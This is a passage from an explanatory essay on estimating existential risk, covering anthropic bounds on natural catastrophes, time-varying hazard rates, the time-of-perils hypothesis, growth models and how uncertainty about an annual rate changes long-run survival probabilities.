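If catastrophes were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region was destroyed, so it would be surprising to find ourselves on a planet that formed as late as the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom calculate that the chance of living on a planet that formed at least this late is 5% if the average time between catastrophes, τ, is 2.5 billion years, 1% if it is 1.6 billion and 0.1% if it is 1.1 billion. They therefore conclude, at 99.9% confidence, that the rate is at most about one catastrophe per billion years, or a risk of 1 in 10 million per century.

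Tegmark and Bostrom did not need to know how long life takes to produce observers. If the hazard rate is constant, a planet that formed early has the same chance of surviving a further four billion years as one that formed late, so the delay before observers appear cancels out when the numbers are rescaled. This is an advantage over the survival argument, which depends on how early science could have arrived. Their method relies partly on simulations of planet formation, but they think errors in these would change the answer by a modest factor at most.

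The limit of one per billion years is far lower than the bounds from human survival because it covers far fewer hazards. It applies only to catastrophes that permanently sterilise or destroy a planet and whose frequency does not depend on human activity. With an extra assumption, Tegmark and Bostrom also extend it to particle accelerators. A supervolcano or a disease that killed every human but left other species alive would not count. For those hazards, the evidence is still the survival record of our own species and its relatives.

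### From the long-run rate to the next century

The right probability for the next hundred years can differ from a low average rate over 200,000 years. People now know a good deal more about asteroids than their average impact rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list one impact by an asteroid at least 1 kilometre across every 500,000 years, or 1 in 5,000 per century. Ord's estimate for the coming century is about 1 in 120,000, which is 24 times lower.

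Asteroids more than 1 kilometre across hit the Earth once in 500,000 years on average, which is a probability of 1 in 5,000 per century. Astronomers have found about 95% of these asteroids and calculated their orbits. If none of those they have found is going to hit the Earth this century, the remaining risk comes from the other 5%. Five per cent of 1 in 5,000 is 1 in 100,000, which is close to Ord's figure. If astronomers had instead found one on course to hit in 2080, the probability for this century would be close to 100% unless somebody could deflect it. The long-run frequency is the same in both cases.

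In both cases the frequency is the right starting point for somebody who has no observations of the sky. The low figure applies only to the period for which astronomers can project the orbits. For a century in the distant future, the best estimate goes back to about 1 in 5,000, leaving aside any future ability to deflect asteroids. These are chances of an impact, and an asteroid 1 kilometre across would probably not cause human extinction, so the chance of extinction is lower still.

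Manheim (2018), in *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, argues that the probability of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than the historical record suggests. He contends that the record is subject to selection effects and that the causes of the risk have changed over time, so a rate from one period may not hold in another. He was responding to earlier analysts, who had reasoned that such pandemics must be rare because there have been so few.

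For most of the past 200,000 years, humans lived in small, scattered groups, and a disease that wiped out one group might never have reached the next. Today an infected passenger can cross the world in a day. People also live in much larger cities and keep moving into places where they can catch diseases from wild animals. Ord mentions germ theory, antibiotics, quarantine and the spread of people across the globe as factors that lower the risk. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it is hard to be sure of the net effect, and he puts the risk from natural pandemics in about the same range as other natural risks.

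His estimate for natural pandemics is 1 in 10,000 over the next hundred years. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* compares it with the 2008 survey at Oxford, in which the median participant put the chance of extinction from a natural pandemic before 2100 at 0.05%. The survey figure is five times higher, even though it covers only extinction and a slightly shorter period. It is still under the 0.11% bound for all natural causes, so a participant could have given that answer without assuming that modern conditions have raised the risk. To reconcile it with the 0.011% bound derived from the genus, they would have to think modern conditions have raised the risk more than fourfold.

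Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use their bounds in the same way to test more alarming claims. For the chance of extinction from a natural disease to exceed 1 in 1,000 a year, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the old risk by at least 14 under their most cautious bound, or by at least 870 under the tightest. Most of the risk would then come from how people live now, so it would be odd to call it natural. It would also be questionable to call a catastrophe natural if it began with a government mistaking a small asteroid for a nuclear attack.

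The bounds don't limit the risk of pandemics that fall short of extinction. The survey's median estimate of the chance that a natural pandemic kills more than a billion people before 2100 was 5%, a hundred times its estimate for extinction. Our species could have survived many disasters that killed a similar share of the people alive at the time.

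## Hazard rates that change over time

A constant rate cannot describe a hazard that people create, reduce or abolish. Nuclear war could not have ended civilisation in 1900, and nobody knows whether it will be more or less likely in 2100 than it is today. The survival formula for such a hazard needs a rate that depends on time, written h(t).

As with a constant rate, cut the years from now to year T into short slices. The chance of surviving one slice is almost exactly exp(−h(t) × length of slice). Getting to year T means surviving every slice, so the chances multiply and the exponents add. The sum of rate × length over all the slices is the area under a graph of h(t), so:

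survival probability to year T = exp(−area under h(t) from now to T)

If the rate is constant, the area is a rectangle and the formula becomes exp(−hT) again. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), a paper on how the pace of technology affects the risk, calls the graph the hazard curve and the area "cumulative risk". The area can be larger than 1, so it is not a probability. An area of 1 means a 63% chance of catastrophe, and an area of 3 means 95%.

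### What a figure for one century leaves open

Ord's 1 in 6 corresponds to an area of −ln(5/6), or 0.182. Any curve with that area between 2020 and 2120 fits his figure, including these three:

| Hazard rate | Risk 2020–2030 | Risk 2020–2120 | Risk 2070–2120, given survival to 2070 | Risk 2120–2220, given survival to 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 0.18% a year | 1.8% | 16.7% | 8.7% | 16.7% |
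| 1.8% a year in the 2050s, otherwise zero | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Rising in a straight line from zero to 0.36% a year in 2120, and onwards at the same slope | 0.2% | 16.7% | 12.8% | 42% |

The 1 in 6 figure alone doesn't show how much of the risk will remain in 2070 or how high the risk will be in the next century. The annual figure of 0.18% is an average over the hundred years and may not be right for any particular year.

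Forecasts for several dates give more information about how the hazard rate changes over time. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, calculates annual rates from a forecasting tournament in which biosecurity experts estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity. Their median estimates were 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. The chance of avoiding such a pandemic is therefore 98.78% up to 2030 and 92% up to 2050. Dividing 92 by 98.78 gives 93.1%, the chance of avoiding one between 2030 and 2050 if none has happened by 2030. The twentieth root of 93.1% is 99.65%, the chance of avoiding one in a single year, so the annual risk is 0.35%.

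The same method gives 0.18% a year before 2030 and 0.05% after 2050, so the forecasts imply that the rate doubles and then falls to a seventh of its peak. Clancy treats this as weak evidence, because there were only 14 of these experts and most of the changes in rate are small compared with the uncertainty in the medians.

### State risk and step risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished the risk of being in a situation (state risk) from the risk of passing from one situation to another (step risk). Trammell and Aschenbrenner call step risk "transition risk".

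Nuclear arsenals pose a state risk, because a crisis or false alarm could set off a war in any year that they exist. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over a hundred years, or 0.001% a year if the rate is steady. At that rate, the risk would be about 1 in 500 if governments kept their arsenals for two centuries, and about 1 in 2,000 if they dismantled them after fifty years. The rate would vary with international relations and the number of weapons, but longer exposure always adds to the cumulative risk.

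The introduction of a new technology can pose a step risk. Suppose the first large-scale use of some technology has a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the technology is harmless afterwards if no catastrophe occurs. Delaying its introduction from 2040 to 2060 leaves the risk at 5%, unless people use the time to make the introduction safer.

A one-time risk, such as a 5% chance of existential catastrophe when a technology is introduced, has no meaningful annual rate. The risk is zero before the introduction and zero afterwards. Spreading the 5% over a century gives 0.05% a year and spreading it over twenty years gives 0.26%, but the choice of period is arbitrary. Projecting 0.05% a year into a second century would add almost another 5%, even though the technology can be introduced only once.

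Suppose a technology has a one-time 5% chance of causing a catastrophe when it arrives. If its arrival date is uncertain, the risk has a kind of annual rate. With a 2% chance of arrival in any given year, the chance of a catastrophe next year is 2% × 5%, or 0.1%. This rate applies only until the technology arrives. Treating it as constant would give a cumulative risk of 18% over two hundred years, although the total can never exceed 5%.

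The chance of surviving both kinds of risk is exp(−area) for the state risks multiplied by the chance of surviving each step. With an area of 0.182 and one step that carries a 5% risk, the chance of survival is 0.833 × 0.95, or about 79%.

A technology can pose both a step risk and a state risk. It may be dangerous to introduce and also create a capability that somebody could misuse in any later year. Delaying such a technology postpones the start of the state risk, even if it doesn't reduce the step risk.

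### Risk this century and risk per century

Saying that existential risk is 1 in 6 per century is much more pessimistic than saying it is 1 in 6 this century, because the first claim also covers later centuries. At a constant 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries.

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) uses 20% as a round number for a pessimistic view of risk this century. He cites Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 and the 2008 Oxford survey, whose median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 19%. He then uses a model, developed by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, in which every century has the same risk r. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives is (1 − r)/r, which is 4 if r is 20% and 999 if r is 0.1%.

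Thorstad says that the constant rate is an assumption, and he relaxes it later in the paper. But when he summarised his argument on a forum, he described the pessimistic view as a claim about "per-century" risk and cited the same two figures in support. A commenter replied that both figures covered only the period to 2100, and doubted that the people who gave them thought the risk averaged 20% in every century, given survival to its start. Thorstad agreed that the wording was misleading. He had defined pessimism as a view about this century in his first draft, but then had to mention the assumption of constant risk so often that readers complained.

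Ord does not expect the risk to stay at 1 in 6 per century. Another commenter pointed out that in *The Precipice* he gives humanity a 50% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. He puts the chance of surviving the first hundred years at 5/6, so the chance of surviving all later centuries, if humanity gets that far, is 0.5 ÷ (5/6), or 60%. That leaves a total risk of 40% for all those later centuries. At a constant 1 in 6 per century, the cumulative risk would reach 40% in less than three centuries.

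### When long-run survival is possible

Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the period risks for successive centuries, each less than 100%. The chance of surviving all of them is:

(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

This product is above zero only if the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite. Because 1 − r is never larger than exp(−r), the product is never larger than exp(−sum). If the sum grows without limit, exp(−sum) falls to zero, and so does the chance of survival.

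The converse also holds. If the sum is finite, then from some century onwards the remaining risks add up to less than one half. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so humanity has a better than even chance of surviving forever once it reaches that century. It also has some chance of reaching that century, and multiplying the two gives a chance of surviving forever that is above zero. In continuous time, Trammell and Aschenbrenner state the equivalent condition as a finite area under the hazard curve.

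The patterns below all start with a risk of 1 in 6 in the first century.

| Risk in later centuries | Survival after 10 centuries | After 1,000 centuries | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 in 6 | 16% | about 1 in 10⁷⁹ | 0% |
| 1 in 7, then 1 in 8, then 1 in 9, and so on | 33% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Falls by a quarter each century | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Halves each century | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If the risk halves each century, the risks add up to 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/24 + …, which is 1/3. The chance of catastrophe is a little less than this sum, about 30%. More than half of it falls in the first century, and almost none after the tenth. If the risk instead falls by a quarter each century, the total chance is almost exactly Ord's 50%, though he did not say he had such a curve in mind.

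Even if the risk per century falls towards zero, a catastrophe is still certain eventually if the risk falls too slowly, as in the row that goes 1 in 6, 1 in 7, 1 in 8. The probability of surviving n centuries in that pattern is 5/(n + 5), because each numerator after the first in 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 × … cancels the denominator before it. This probability approaches zero as n grows.

"Forever" here excludes natural hazards. Any constant natural rate, however low, makes the area under the hazard curve infinite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if humanity avoided destroying itself, it would eventually succumb to a natural catastrophe. At a rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, the lowest of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper bounds, that would take 870,000 years on average.

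### The time of perils

The time-of-perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high for a limited period and then falls permanently to a very low level. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets inventing technologies that could destroy them. In his account, some perish, while others learn to limit these technologies and survive.

In Thorstad's version, risk is high for N centuries and low afterwards. If the high risk is 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving a perilous period of two centuries, 33% for five, 11% for ten and only about 1 in 70,000 for fifty. If it survives, it could expect to last about another 100 centuries if risk falls to 1% per century, and about 1,000 if risk falls to 0.1%. Thorstad argues that reducing risk now has astronomical value only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is low.

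Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that anyone who thinks the rate is high today must either accept some form of the hypothesis or give up hope of a long future. This follows from the finite-sum condition. It isn't evidence that the hypothesis is true, since humanity may not have a long future.

Thorstad starts with a reason to expect existential risk to rise. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technologies. Future technologies will be even more powerful, so by the same reasoning the risk should keep rising. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain what will reverse the trend.

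One explanation is that humanity will become wiser. Sagan and Ord both describe the danger as power that has outgrown wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity will acquire "civilizational virtues" such as patience and unity. Thorstad thinks this explanation lacks detail. If nations became so united that they acted as one, their world government would represent twenty times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population, and less than seven times as many as India or China. He reckons that preventing an existential catastrophe would then be at most twenty times as important to that government as to any of these countries, which he thinks is far too small a change to end the time of perils. He also expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

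The twentyfold limit applies to how much more a government would care about the risk, and the risk itself could fall by a larger or smaller factor. If the risk were easy to reduce, a government that cared twenty times as much might reduce it a hundredfold. Still, Thorstad's objection shows that nobody has explained how greater wisdom would reduce the risk that much.

Another explanation is that people will settle other planets, so no single disaster can reach everyone. Thorstad accepts that this would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these contribute very little to the total risk. Ord puts all natural risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 10,000 and the risk from climate change, which settlement might also reduce, at 1 in 1,000. Removing both would lower his total from 16.7% to about 16.6%. Most of the rest comes from engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence.

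Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could end the period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks. He considers an economic argument the strongest.

### How growth could raise the rate and then lower it

The environmental Kuznets curve is the idea that pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once people are rich enough to pay for clean air. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner 2020) applies this idea to existential risk. In its model, consumption raises the hazard rate and spending on safety lowers it. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so they shift labour and research towards safety. With suitable parameters, the hazard rate rises and then falls fast enough to leave a chance of long-run survival.

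Thorstad objected that technology, not consumption, drives the dangers that most pessimists worry about, such as engineered pandemics. He added that safety research can create its own risks, since a system that could deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper replaced the original model with one that they believe meets Thorstad's criticism. They begin with a version that contains no policy. Its hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is, so the area under the curve depends on how long humanity spends at each level of technology. If the development ahead has an area of 0.182, passing through it twice as fast halves the area and cuts the risk from 16.7% to 8.7%. This holds only if every technology that affects the risk speeds up equally. If technology stops advancing while the rate is above zero, the rate stays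 where it is and a catastrophe is eventually certain. The version without policy gives no reason to think that the rate will ever fall.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster growth is fatal. Suppose the hazard rate is A × x, where the technology level A grows with time t and a safety factor x shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², however fast A grows. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the area under the hazard curve is 2 and the chance of long-run survival is about 14%. If A grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the rate still falls towards zero, but so slowly that the area is infinite and the chance of long-run survival is zero.

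In the version with policy, a planner chooses the share x of potential consumption that people actually enjoy and gives up the rest for safety. This could mean spending money on detecting pandemics or banning a profitable but risky process. The hazard rate is:

h = k × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

Here k is a constant, and α and β measure how strongly the rate responds to technology and to the planner's choice of x. Because α is above zero, better technology raises the rate if x stays the same. For example, if α = 1 and β = 2, the rate doubles when technology doubles and people consume everything it makes possible. If the planner instead halves x when technology doubles, consumption stays the same and the rate halves, because 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2.

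The hazard rate can fall while consumption grows. With the same α and β, suppose the planner cuts x by 40% each time technology doubles. Consumption then rises by 20% per doubling, because 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, while the hazard rate falls by 28%, because 2 × 0.6² = 0.72. Technology grows at a constant percentage rate in the model, so it doubles at regular intervals. The hazard rate therefore shrinks by the same proportion in each interval, which makes the area under its curve finite.

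The planner would choose this only once people are richer. While people are poor, extra consumption is very valuable to them and the future is worth less, so it makes sense to adopt risky technologies as they arrive. Later, the hazard rate falls fast enough for long-run survival if the value of extra consumption declines sharply enough as people get richer. This holds at any discount rate, even if the planner has no special concern for distant generations.

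Putting technology directly into the hazard rate answers the complaint that the 2020 model treated consumption as the source of risk, but not Thorstad's other objection, that governments won't behave like the planner. Safety benefits the whole world, so each country would prefer the others to pay for it. A commenter in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that countries, however rich, may spend money on dangerous weapons for fear of falling behind their rivals. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth can raise the risk if policy fails badly enough. The model shows how a time of perils could end, but it leaves out the politics that will affect whether it ends that way.

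In the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, published on 23 December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask instead which growth rate minimises the risk. They criticise earlier work for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe, which is false if any dangerous technology already exists. They conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

Step risk complicates this. If each dangerous experiment has a fixed chance of disaster, bringing the experiments forward leaves their total risk unchanged, according to a passage from the new version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter. But if doubling the pace of experiments more than doubles the hazard rate, faster growth raises the step risk, and the safest growth rate may be finite, though it is still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

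2PM's conclusion that pausing technology "merely increases exposure time" is too strong for a temporary pause. At a state risk of 0.18% a year, a ten-year pause adds about 1.8 percentage points of risk. The pause would still reduce total risk if people used those years to cut the risk of a later step from 5% to 3%.

### Clancy's annual rate for a dangerous period

Clancy uses "time of perils" more narrowly, for a period in which small groups can engineer far deadlier viruses than nature has produced. To estimate the annual risk of extinction during this period, he starts from the tournament's median forecasts of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100. These were 0.01% for superforecasters (people with a strong record in short-term forecasting) and 1% for the biosecurity experts.

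1. He adjusts for the chance that something else transforms the world first. For the experts, he adds a 5.1% chance of extinction from other causes to a 25% chance of explosive economic growth, his stand-in for transformative AI. That leaves a 69.9% chance that the world stays roughly as it is until 2100. He assumes that engineered pandemics are impossible otherwise, so the experts' risk in a roughly unchanged world is 1% ÷ 0.699, or 1.43%. The superforecasters' figure stays at about 0.01%.
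2. He assumes that nobody can engineer an extinction-level virus before the dangerous period begins. From the forecasts of lesser pandemics, he chooses a start of 2038 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the experts.
3. He assumes a constant annual risk r from the start until 2100 and solves (1 − r)^(2100 − start) = 1 − P, where P is the adjusted risk.

For the experts, the exponent is 2100 − 2037 = 63 and r is 1 − (1 − 0.0143)^(1/63), or 0.0229% a year. For the superforecasters, the exponent is 62 and r is 0.00016% a year. Both match Clancy's results. His printed formula gives the forecast period as 2023 to 2050, but this must be a slip, because the forecasts and the exponent both run to 2100. Using 2050 as the end date would spread the experts' risk over only 13 years and give 0.11% a year, which is almost five times too high.

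The experts' annual rate of 0.0229% applies only from the assumed start. Applying it to all 77 years from 2023 to 2100 would give a risk of 1.7% instead of 1.43%. The rate also holds only if nothing else has transformed the world in the meantime.

A later start leaves fewer years for the same total risk, so the annual rate has to be higher:

| Assumed start | Superforecasters, per year | Biosecurity experts, per year | Experts' rate continued for a full century |
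|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.00013% | 0.019% | 1.9% |
| 2030 | 0.00014% | 0.021% | 2.0% |
| 2037 | 0.00016% | 0.023% | 2.3% |
| 2050 | 0.00020% | 0.029% | 2.8% |
| 2075 | 0.00040% | 0.058% | 5.6% |
| 2090 | 0.0010% | 0.14% | 13% |

Moving the start from 2030 to 2050 raises the rate by 40%, which is small compared with the roughly 140-fold difference between the two groups' rates. A very late start has a much larger effect, particularly on risk after 2100, because Clancy assumes the risk continues at the same rate until something transforms civilisation. Every row fits the same forecasts for 2100, but the experts' risk over a full century at the final rate ranges from 1.9% to 13%.

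Assuming a constant rate within the period also affects the estimate of annual risk. Clancy's adjusted forecasts for lesser engineered pandemics imply a rate of 0.53% a year between 2037 and 2050, and 0.13% after that. (One of his tables has 0.58% for the earlier years, but his text has 0.53%, which matches his formula for a start in 2037.) If the experts' extinction risk followed the same pattern, it would be about 0.06% a year until 2050 and 0.014% afterwards. The total by 2100 would still be 1.43%, but the annual risk at the end of the century would be about 40% lower than Clancy's constant rate.

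## Compounding a rate that is itself uncertain

Clancy's two groups of forecasters imply annual extinction risks that differ by a factor of about 140. If the true rate is constant but unknown, someone who trusts both groups equally would overstate the risk over a century by averaging the two rates and compounding the average with the constant-rate formula.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the annual risk of a catastrophe is either 1% or 0.01%, and has equal credence in each, meaning that she gives each a 50% probability. For next year, her probability of a catastrophe is simply the mean of the two rates, 0.505%. For the next hundred years, she could do either of two calculations:

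- Compound the mean rate. The chance of survival is 0.99495^100, or 60%, so the risk is 40%.
- Work out the chance of survival at each rate and average the results. It is 37% at the high rate and 99% at the low rate, which averages to 68%, so the risk is 32%.

The correct answer is 32%. Compounding 0.505% gives the right risk only if the rate is 0.505%, and she is certain that it isn't.

Among 10,000 possible futures, half with each rate, catastrophe ends about 50 in the first year, nearly all in the high-rate half. By the hundredth year, about 1,850 high-rate futures remain, so catastrophe ends about 19 futures that year. Compounding the mean rate gives 31 losses in the hundredth year, because it keeps the average risk among the remaining futures at its first-year level.

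### The inequality

The probability of surviving n years, (1 − r)^n, falls as the annual risk r rises, but by less and less. Over a century, raising r from 0 to 1% lowers the survival probability by 63 percentage points, while raising r from 1% to 2% lowers it by only 23. A graph of survival against r therefore lies below a straight line drawn between any two of its points, so averaging the survival probabilities for two rates gives a higher figure than calculating survival from the average rate.

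Let E[x] be the average of x, weighted by credence. Then:

E[(1 − r)^n] ≥ (1 − E[r])^n

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which applies to any curve that sags in this way. The two sides are equal if n is 1 or if the forecaster is certain of the rate. Over two years, the difference between them is exactly the variance of r, a standard measure of how spread out her credences are. The difference is tiny at first, but it grows with time:

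| Years | Risk, averaging the survival probabilities | Risk, compounding the mean rate | Expected annual rate after surviving that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8% | 4.9% | 0.48% |
| 100 | 32% | 40% | 0.28% |
| 200 | 44% | 64% | 0.13% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 99.4% | 0.010% |

### A rate that falls only on paper

The expected rate in the last column falls because survival is evidence for the lower rate. A century without a catastrophe is 2.7 times as probable at 0.01% a year as at 1%. After such a century, the forecaster uses Bayes' theorem to raise her credence in the low rate from 50% to 73%. Her expected annual rate becomes 0.27 × 1% + 0.73 × 0.01%, or about 0.28%, although the actual rate has not changed.

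The 32% is correct whether or not anyone is alive to revise these credences. She calculates it today, and the calculation already reflects that futures lasting a century will mostly be low-rate ones.

If a hazard really falls, for example because governments dismantle their weapons, the rate drops even for somebody who already knew it. The forecaster's expected rate falls only because she didn't know the true one, and it would jump back up if she later discovered that the true rate was 1%. Confusing these two kinds of decline could lead people to credit a policy that did nothing. If governments had signed a useless treaty halfway through the century, her estimate would still have nearly halved by the end.

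Subscription companies see a similar pattern. Among customers who joined at the same time, the share who renew typically rises from one year to the next. *"How to Project Customer Retention" Revisited*, by Fader, Hardie and colleagues, describes a standard model in which no customer becomes more loyal, and the renewal rate rises because the customers most likely to leave do so early. A company with thousands of customers may be able to find out whether individuals also change. Humanity has only one history, so we cannot tell from its survival alone whether a hazard has fallen or was low from the start.

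### The beta prior

Few people's beliefs about a hazard consist of exactly two rates. A convenient way to spread credence over every annual probability from 0 to 100% is a beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, and gives each annual probability r a weight proportional to r^(a−1) × (1 − r)^(b−1). Roughly speaking, it describes somebody whose evidence is worth a + b years of records containing a events. It leads to three simple formulas:

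- expected annual rate now: a/(a + b)
- expected annual rate after n years without the event: a/(a + b + n)
- chance of surviving n years: b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1)

Each year without the event adds 1 to b, which lowers the expected rate. The survival formula multiplies the chances of getting through each year, using the lower expected rate each time. Pananos (2023), in a tutorial on forecasting subscriptions, writes the same product as B(a, b + n)/B(a, b), where B is the beta function, which many statistical programs include.

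If a and b are both 1, the second formula becomes Laplace's rule of succession, which Critch and Krueger used for natural extinction risk.

The size of a + b shows how firmly somebody holds an estimate. A prior with a = 1 and b = 99 and one with a = 5 and b = 495 both have a mean of 1% a year, but a few decades without the event would lower the expected rate much more under the first. Compounding the mean rate is a good approximation when the period is much shorter than a + b years.

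For continuous time, the matching choice is a gamma distribution over the hazard rate, with shape a and rate b. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* gives the updating rule: t years without the event add t to b and leave a unchanged. The chance of surviving t years is (b/(b + t))^a.

### Forecasts of nuclear war

*What is the Probability of a Nuclear War?* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, compounds the researcher Luisa Rodriguez's estimate of 1.17% a year and calculates that a child with a life expectancy of 75 years has a nearly 60% chance of living to see a nuclear war. The formula treats 1.17% as a known rate, which years without a war would give no reason to revise. But Rodriguez had combined historical evidence, expert opinion and forecasts, and warned that all of these had serious limitations. An estimate that uncertain ought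 to fall after seventy years without a nuclear war.

The table shows the effect of holding the same 1.17% with different degrees of confidence.

| a | Years of evidence (a + b) | Risk over 75 years | Expected annual rate after 75 years without a nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of the rate | no limit | 59% | 1.17% |
| 5 | 427 | 56% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 85 | 47% | 0.62% |
| 0.5 | 43 | 40% | 0.42% |

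The nuclear age is only about eighty years old, so the row with 85 years of evidence seems to match the available evidence much better than the first row does. A risk of 47% is still alarming, and the blog's main point holds after the correction.

Some readers of Marginal Revolution objected that the yearly probabilities are not independent. The blog replied that this could make the total larger as well as smaller. That is true of dependence in general, since the annual risk might rise over time, but uncertainty about a constant rate can only make the total smaller. A later post, *Cumulative probabilities for nuclear war* (2022), gave figures from the researcher Max Roser and warned readers not to treat them as exact on the question of independence.

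All of this applies to the mean rate, but many published estimates are medians, and compounding a median can understate the risk. Alfano (2026), in *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, estimates the rate of nuclear war under Cold War conditions by multiplying the frequency of close calls by the chance that one escalates. In his moderate scenario, the record contains about half of all close calls, and the chance of escalation has a median of 1.1%, with a 90% range from 0.1% to 12%. Seven recorded close calls in 41 years then imply a rate of 7 ÷ (0.5 × 41) × 1.1%, or about 0.38% a year.

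Compounding this central rate over a century gives a risk of 31%. The range for the probability of escalation extends much further above the median than below it, so the mean rate is higher, at about 1.75% a year, and compounding that gives a risk of 83%. Averaging the century-long survival probabilities over Alfano's assumptions instead gives a risk of about 43%. He warns that, with so few incidents, the results mostly reflect the escalation probabilities he assumed.

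### Working backwards from a long-range forecast

Inferring somebody's annual rate from their forecast for a long period is harder, because the inverse formula for a constant rate gives too low an answer if the forecaster was uncertain about the rate.

The error is small for short periods and low risks. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people by 2045 at 5%. If we treat the period as twenty years, that 5% corresponds to a known constant rate of 0.256% a year, or to a beta prior with a = 1 and a mean of 0.262%. The disagreement between forecasters matters far more, since the public's estimate was 10% and the superforecasters' was about 1%.

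A forecast of 50% risk over a century implies an annual rate of 0.7% if the rate is known. If the rate is uncertain and has a beta prior, the same forecast implies a mean annual rate of 1.0% when the shape parameter a is 1, and 1.5% when a is 0.5. Uncertainty about the rate makes less difference to Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, which implies 0.18% a year if the rate is known and a mean of 0.20% when a is 1. These figures assume that risk accumulates year by year, which may not be true of much of the risk in Ord's estimate.

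A single forecast cannot determine both a and b, so whoever converts it has to guess how confident the forecaster was. The conversion also depends on how she arrived at the number. If she thought of an annual rate and compounded it, the ordinary inverse formula recovers that rate exactly, but her long-range forecast was higher than her own beliefs imply. If she judged the century as a whole, the formula understates her risk for next year. Another approach is to start with one's own prior and treat her forecast as a noisy measurement of the century's risk, which requires guessing how noisy it is.

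Forecasts for two dates from the same person can help show whether that person is uncertain about the annual rate. A 9.1% risk over ten years and 50% over a hundred fit a beta prior for the rate with a = 1 and b = 100, whereas a known constant rate that gave the same 50% would give only 6.7% over ten years. But somebody who expects the hazard to fall could give the same pair of answers. The experts' uncertainty about the rate could therefore explain part of the fall after 2050 in the rates that Clancy derived for engineered pandemics. It could not explain the rise before 2050, because uncertainty about a constant rate can only make the expected rate fall over time.

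### Thousands of years

Uncertainty about the rate has its largest effect over long periods. If the risk is known to be 0.1% a year, the figure used in the Stern Review, humanity has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving another 10,000 years. With 90% credence in that rate and 10% in a rate of one in a million a year, the chance is almost 10%, because humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving at the lower rate. Compounding the mean of the two rates would give only about 1 in 8,000.

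*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that Stern's rate is at least ten times too high. Someone who considers annual rates of 0.1% and 0.01% equally likely has an expected rate of 0.055% for next year. If humanity survives, the expected rate falls to 0.036% after a thousand years and to 0.010% after ten thousand.

Economists know this drift towards the lowest rate from a debate about discounting, the practice of giving less weight to benefits that arrive later. At a constant discount rate r, a dollar in t years is worth exp(−rt) dollars today, the same formula as for survival at a hazard rate of r. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considered how to discount when nobody knows which rate will apply. He averaged the values exp(−rt) instead of the rates themselves. The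 effective rate at time t is then a weighted average of the possible rates, in which each rate has a weight of:

(probability of the rate) × exp(−rate × t)

The weight of a high rate shrinks faster than that of a low one. The ratio of the high rate's weight to the low rate's is proportional to exp(−difference × t), which approaches zero, so eventually only the lowest rate matters. When the rates are hazard rates, these weights, rescaled to add up to 100%, are the credences that Bayes' theorem gives after t years of survival. Weitzman also shows that, if each possible rate is constant, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates under these weights. It stops falling once one rate has all the weight.

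Other economists pointed out that averaging future values instead of present values favours the highest rate. Freeman (2010) defended Weitzman by proving that the rule based on future values can reject projects that make people better off on average. The dispute does not affect survival probabilities, because the overall chance of surviving to a date is by definition the credence-weighted average of the chances at each possible rate.

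Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, applied the idea to rewards that might never arrive. People in experiments often discount the near future steeply and the distant future gently, as if the hazard fell with time. *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) gives the example of people who prefer $50 now to $100 in six months, but would rather have $100 in nine months than $50 in three. A constant hazard of unknown size can explain this. If credence in a hazard rate h is proportional to exp(−h/k), where k is the mean rate, the average survival probability is:

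1/(1 + kt)

This is the gamma formula with a = 1. At a mean hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 1 in 11, whereas compounding the mean gives about 1 in 22,000.

### The tail of the prior

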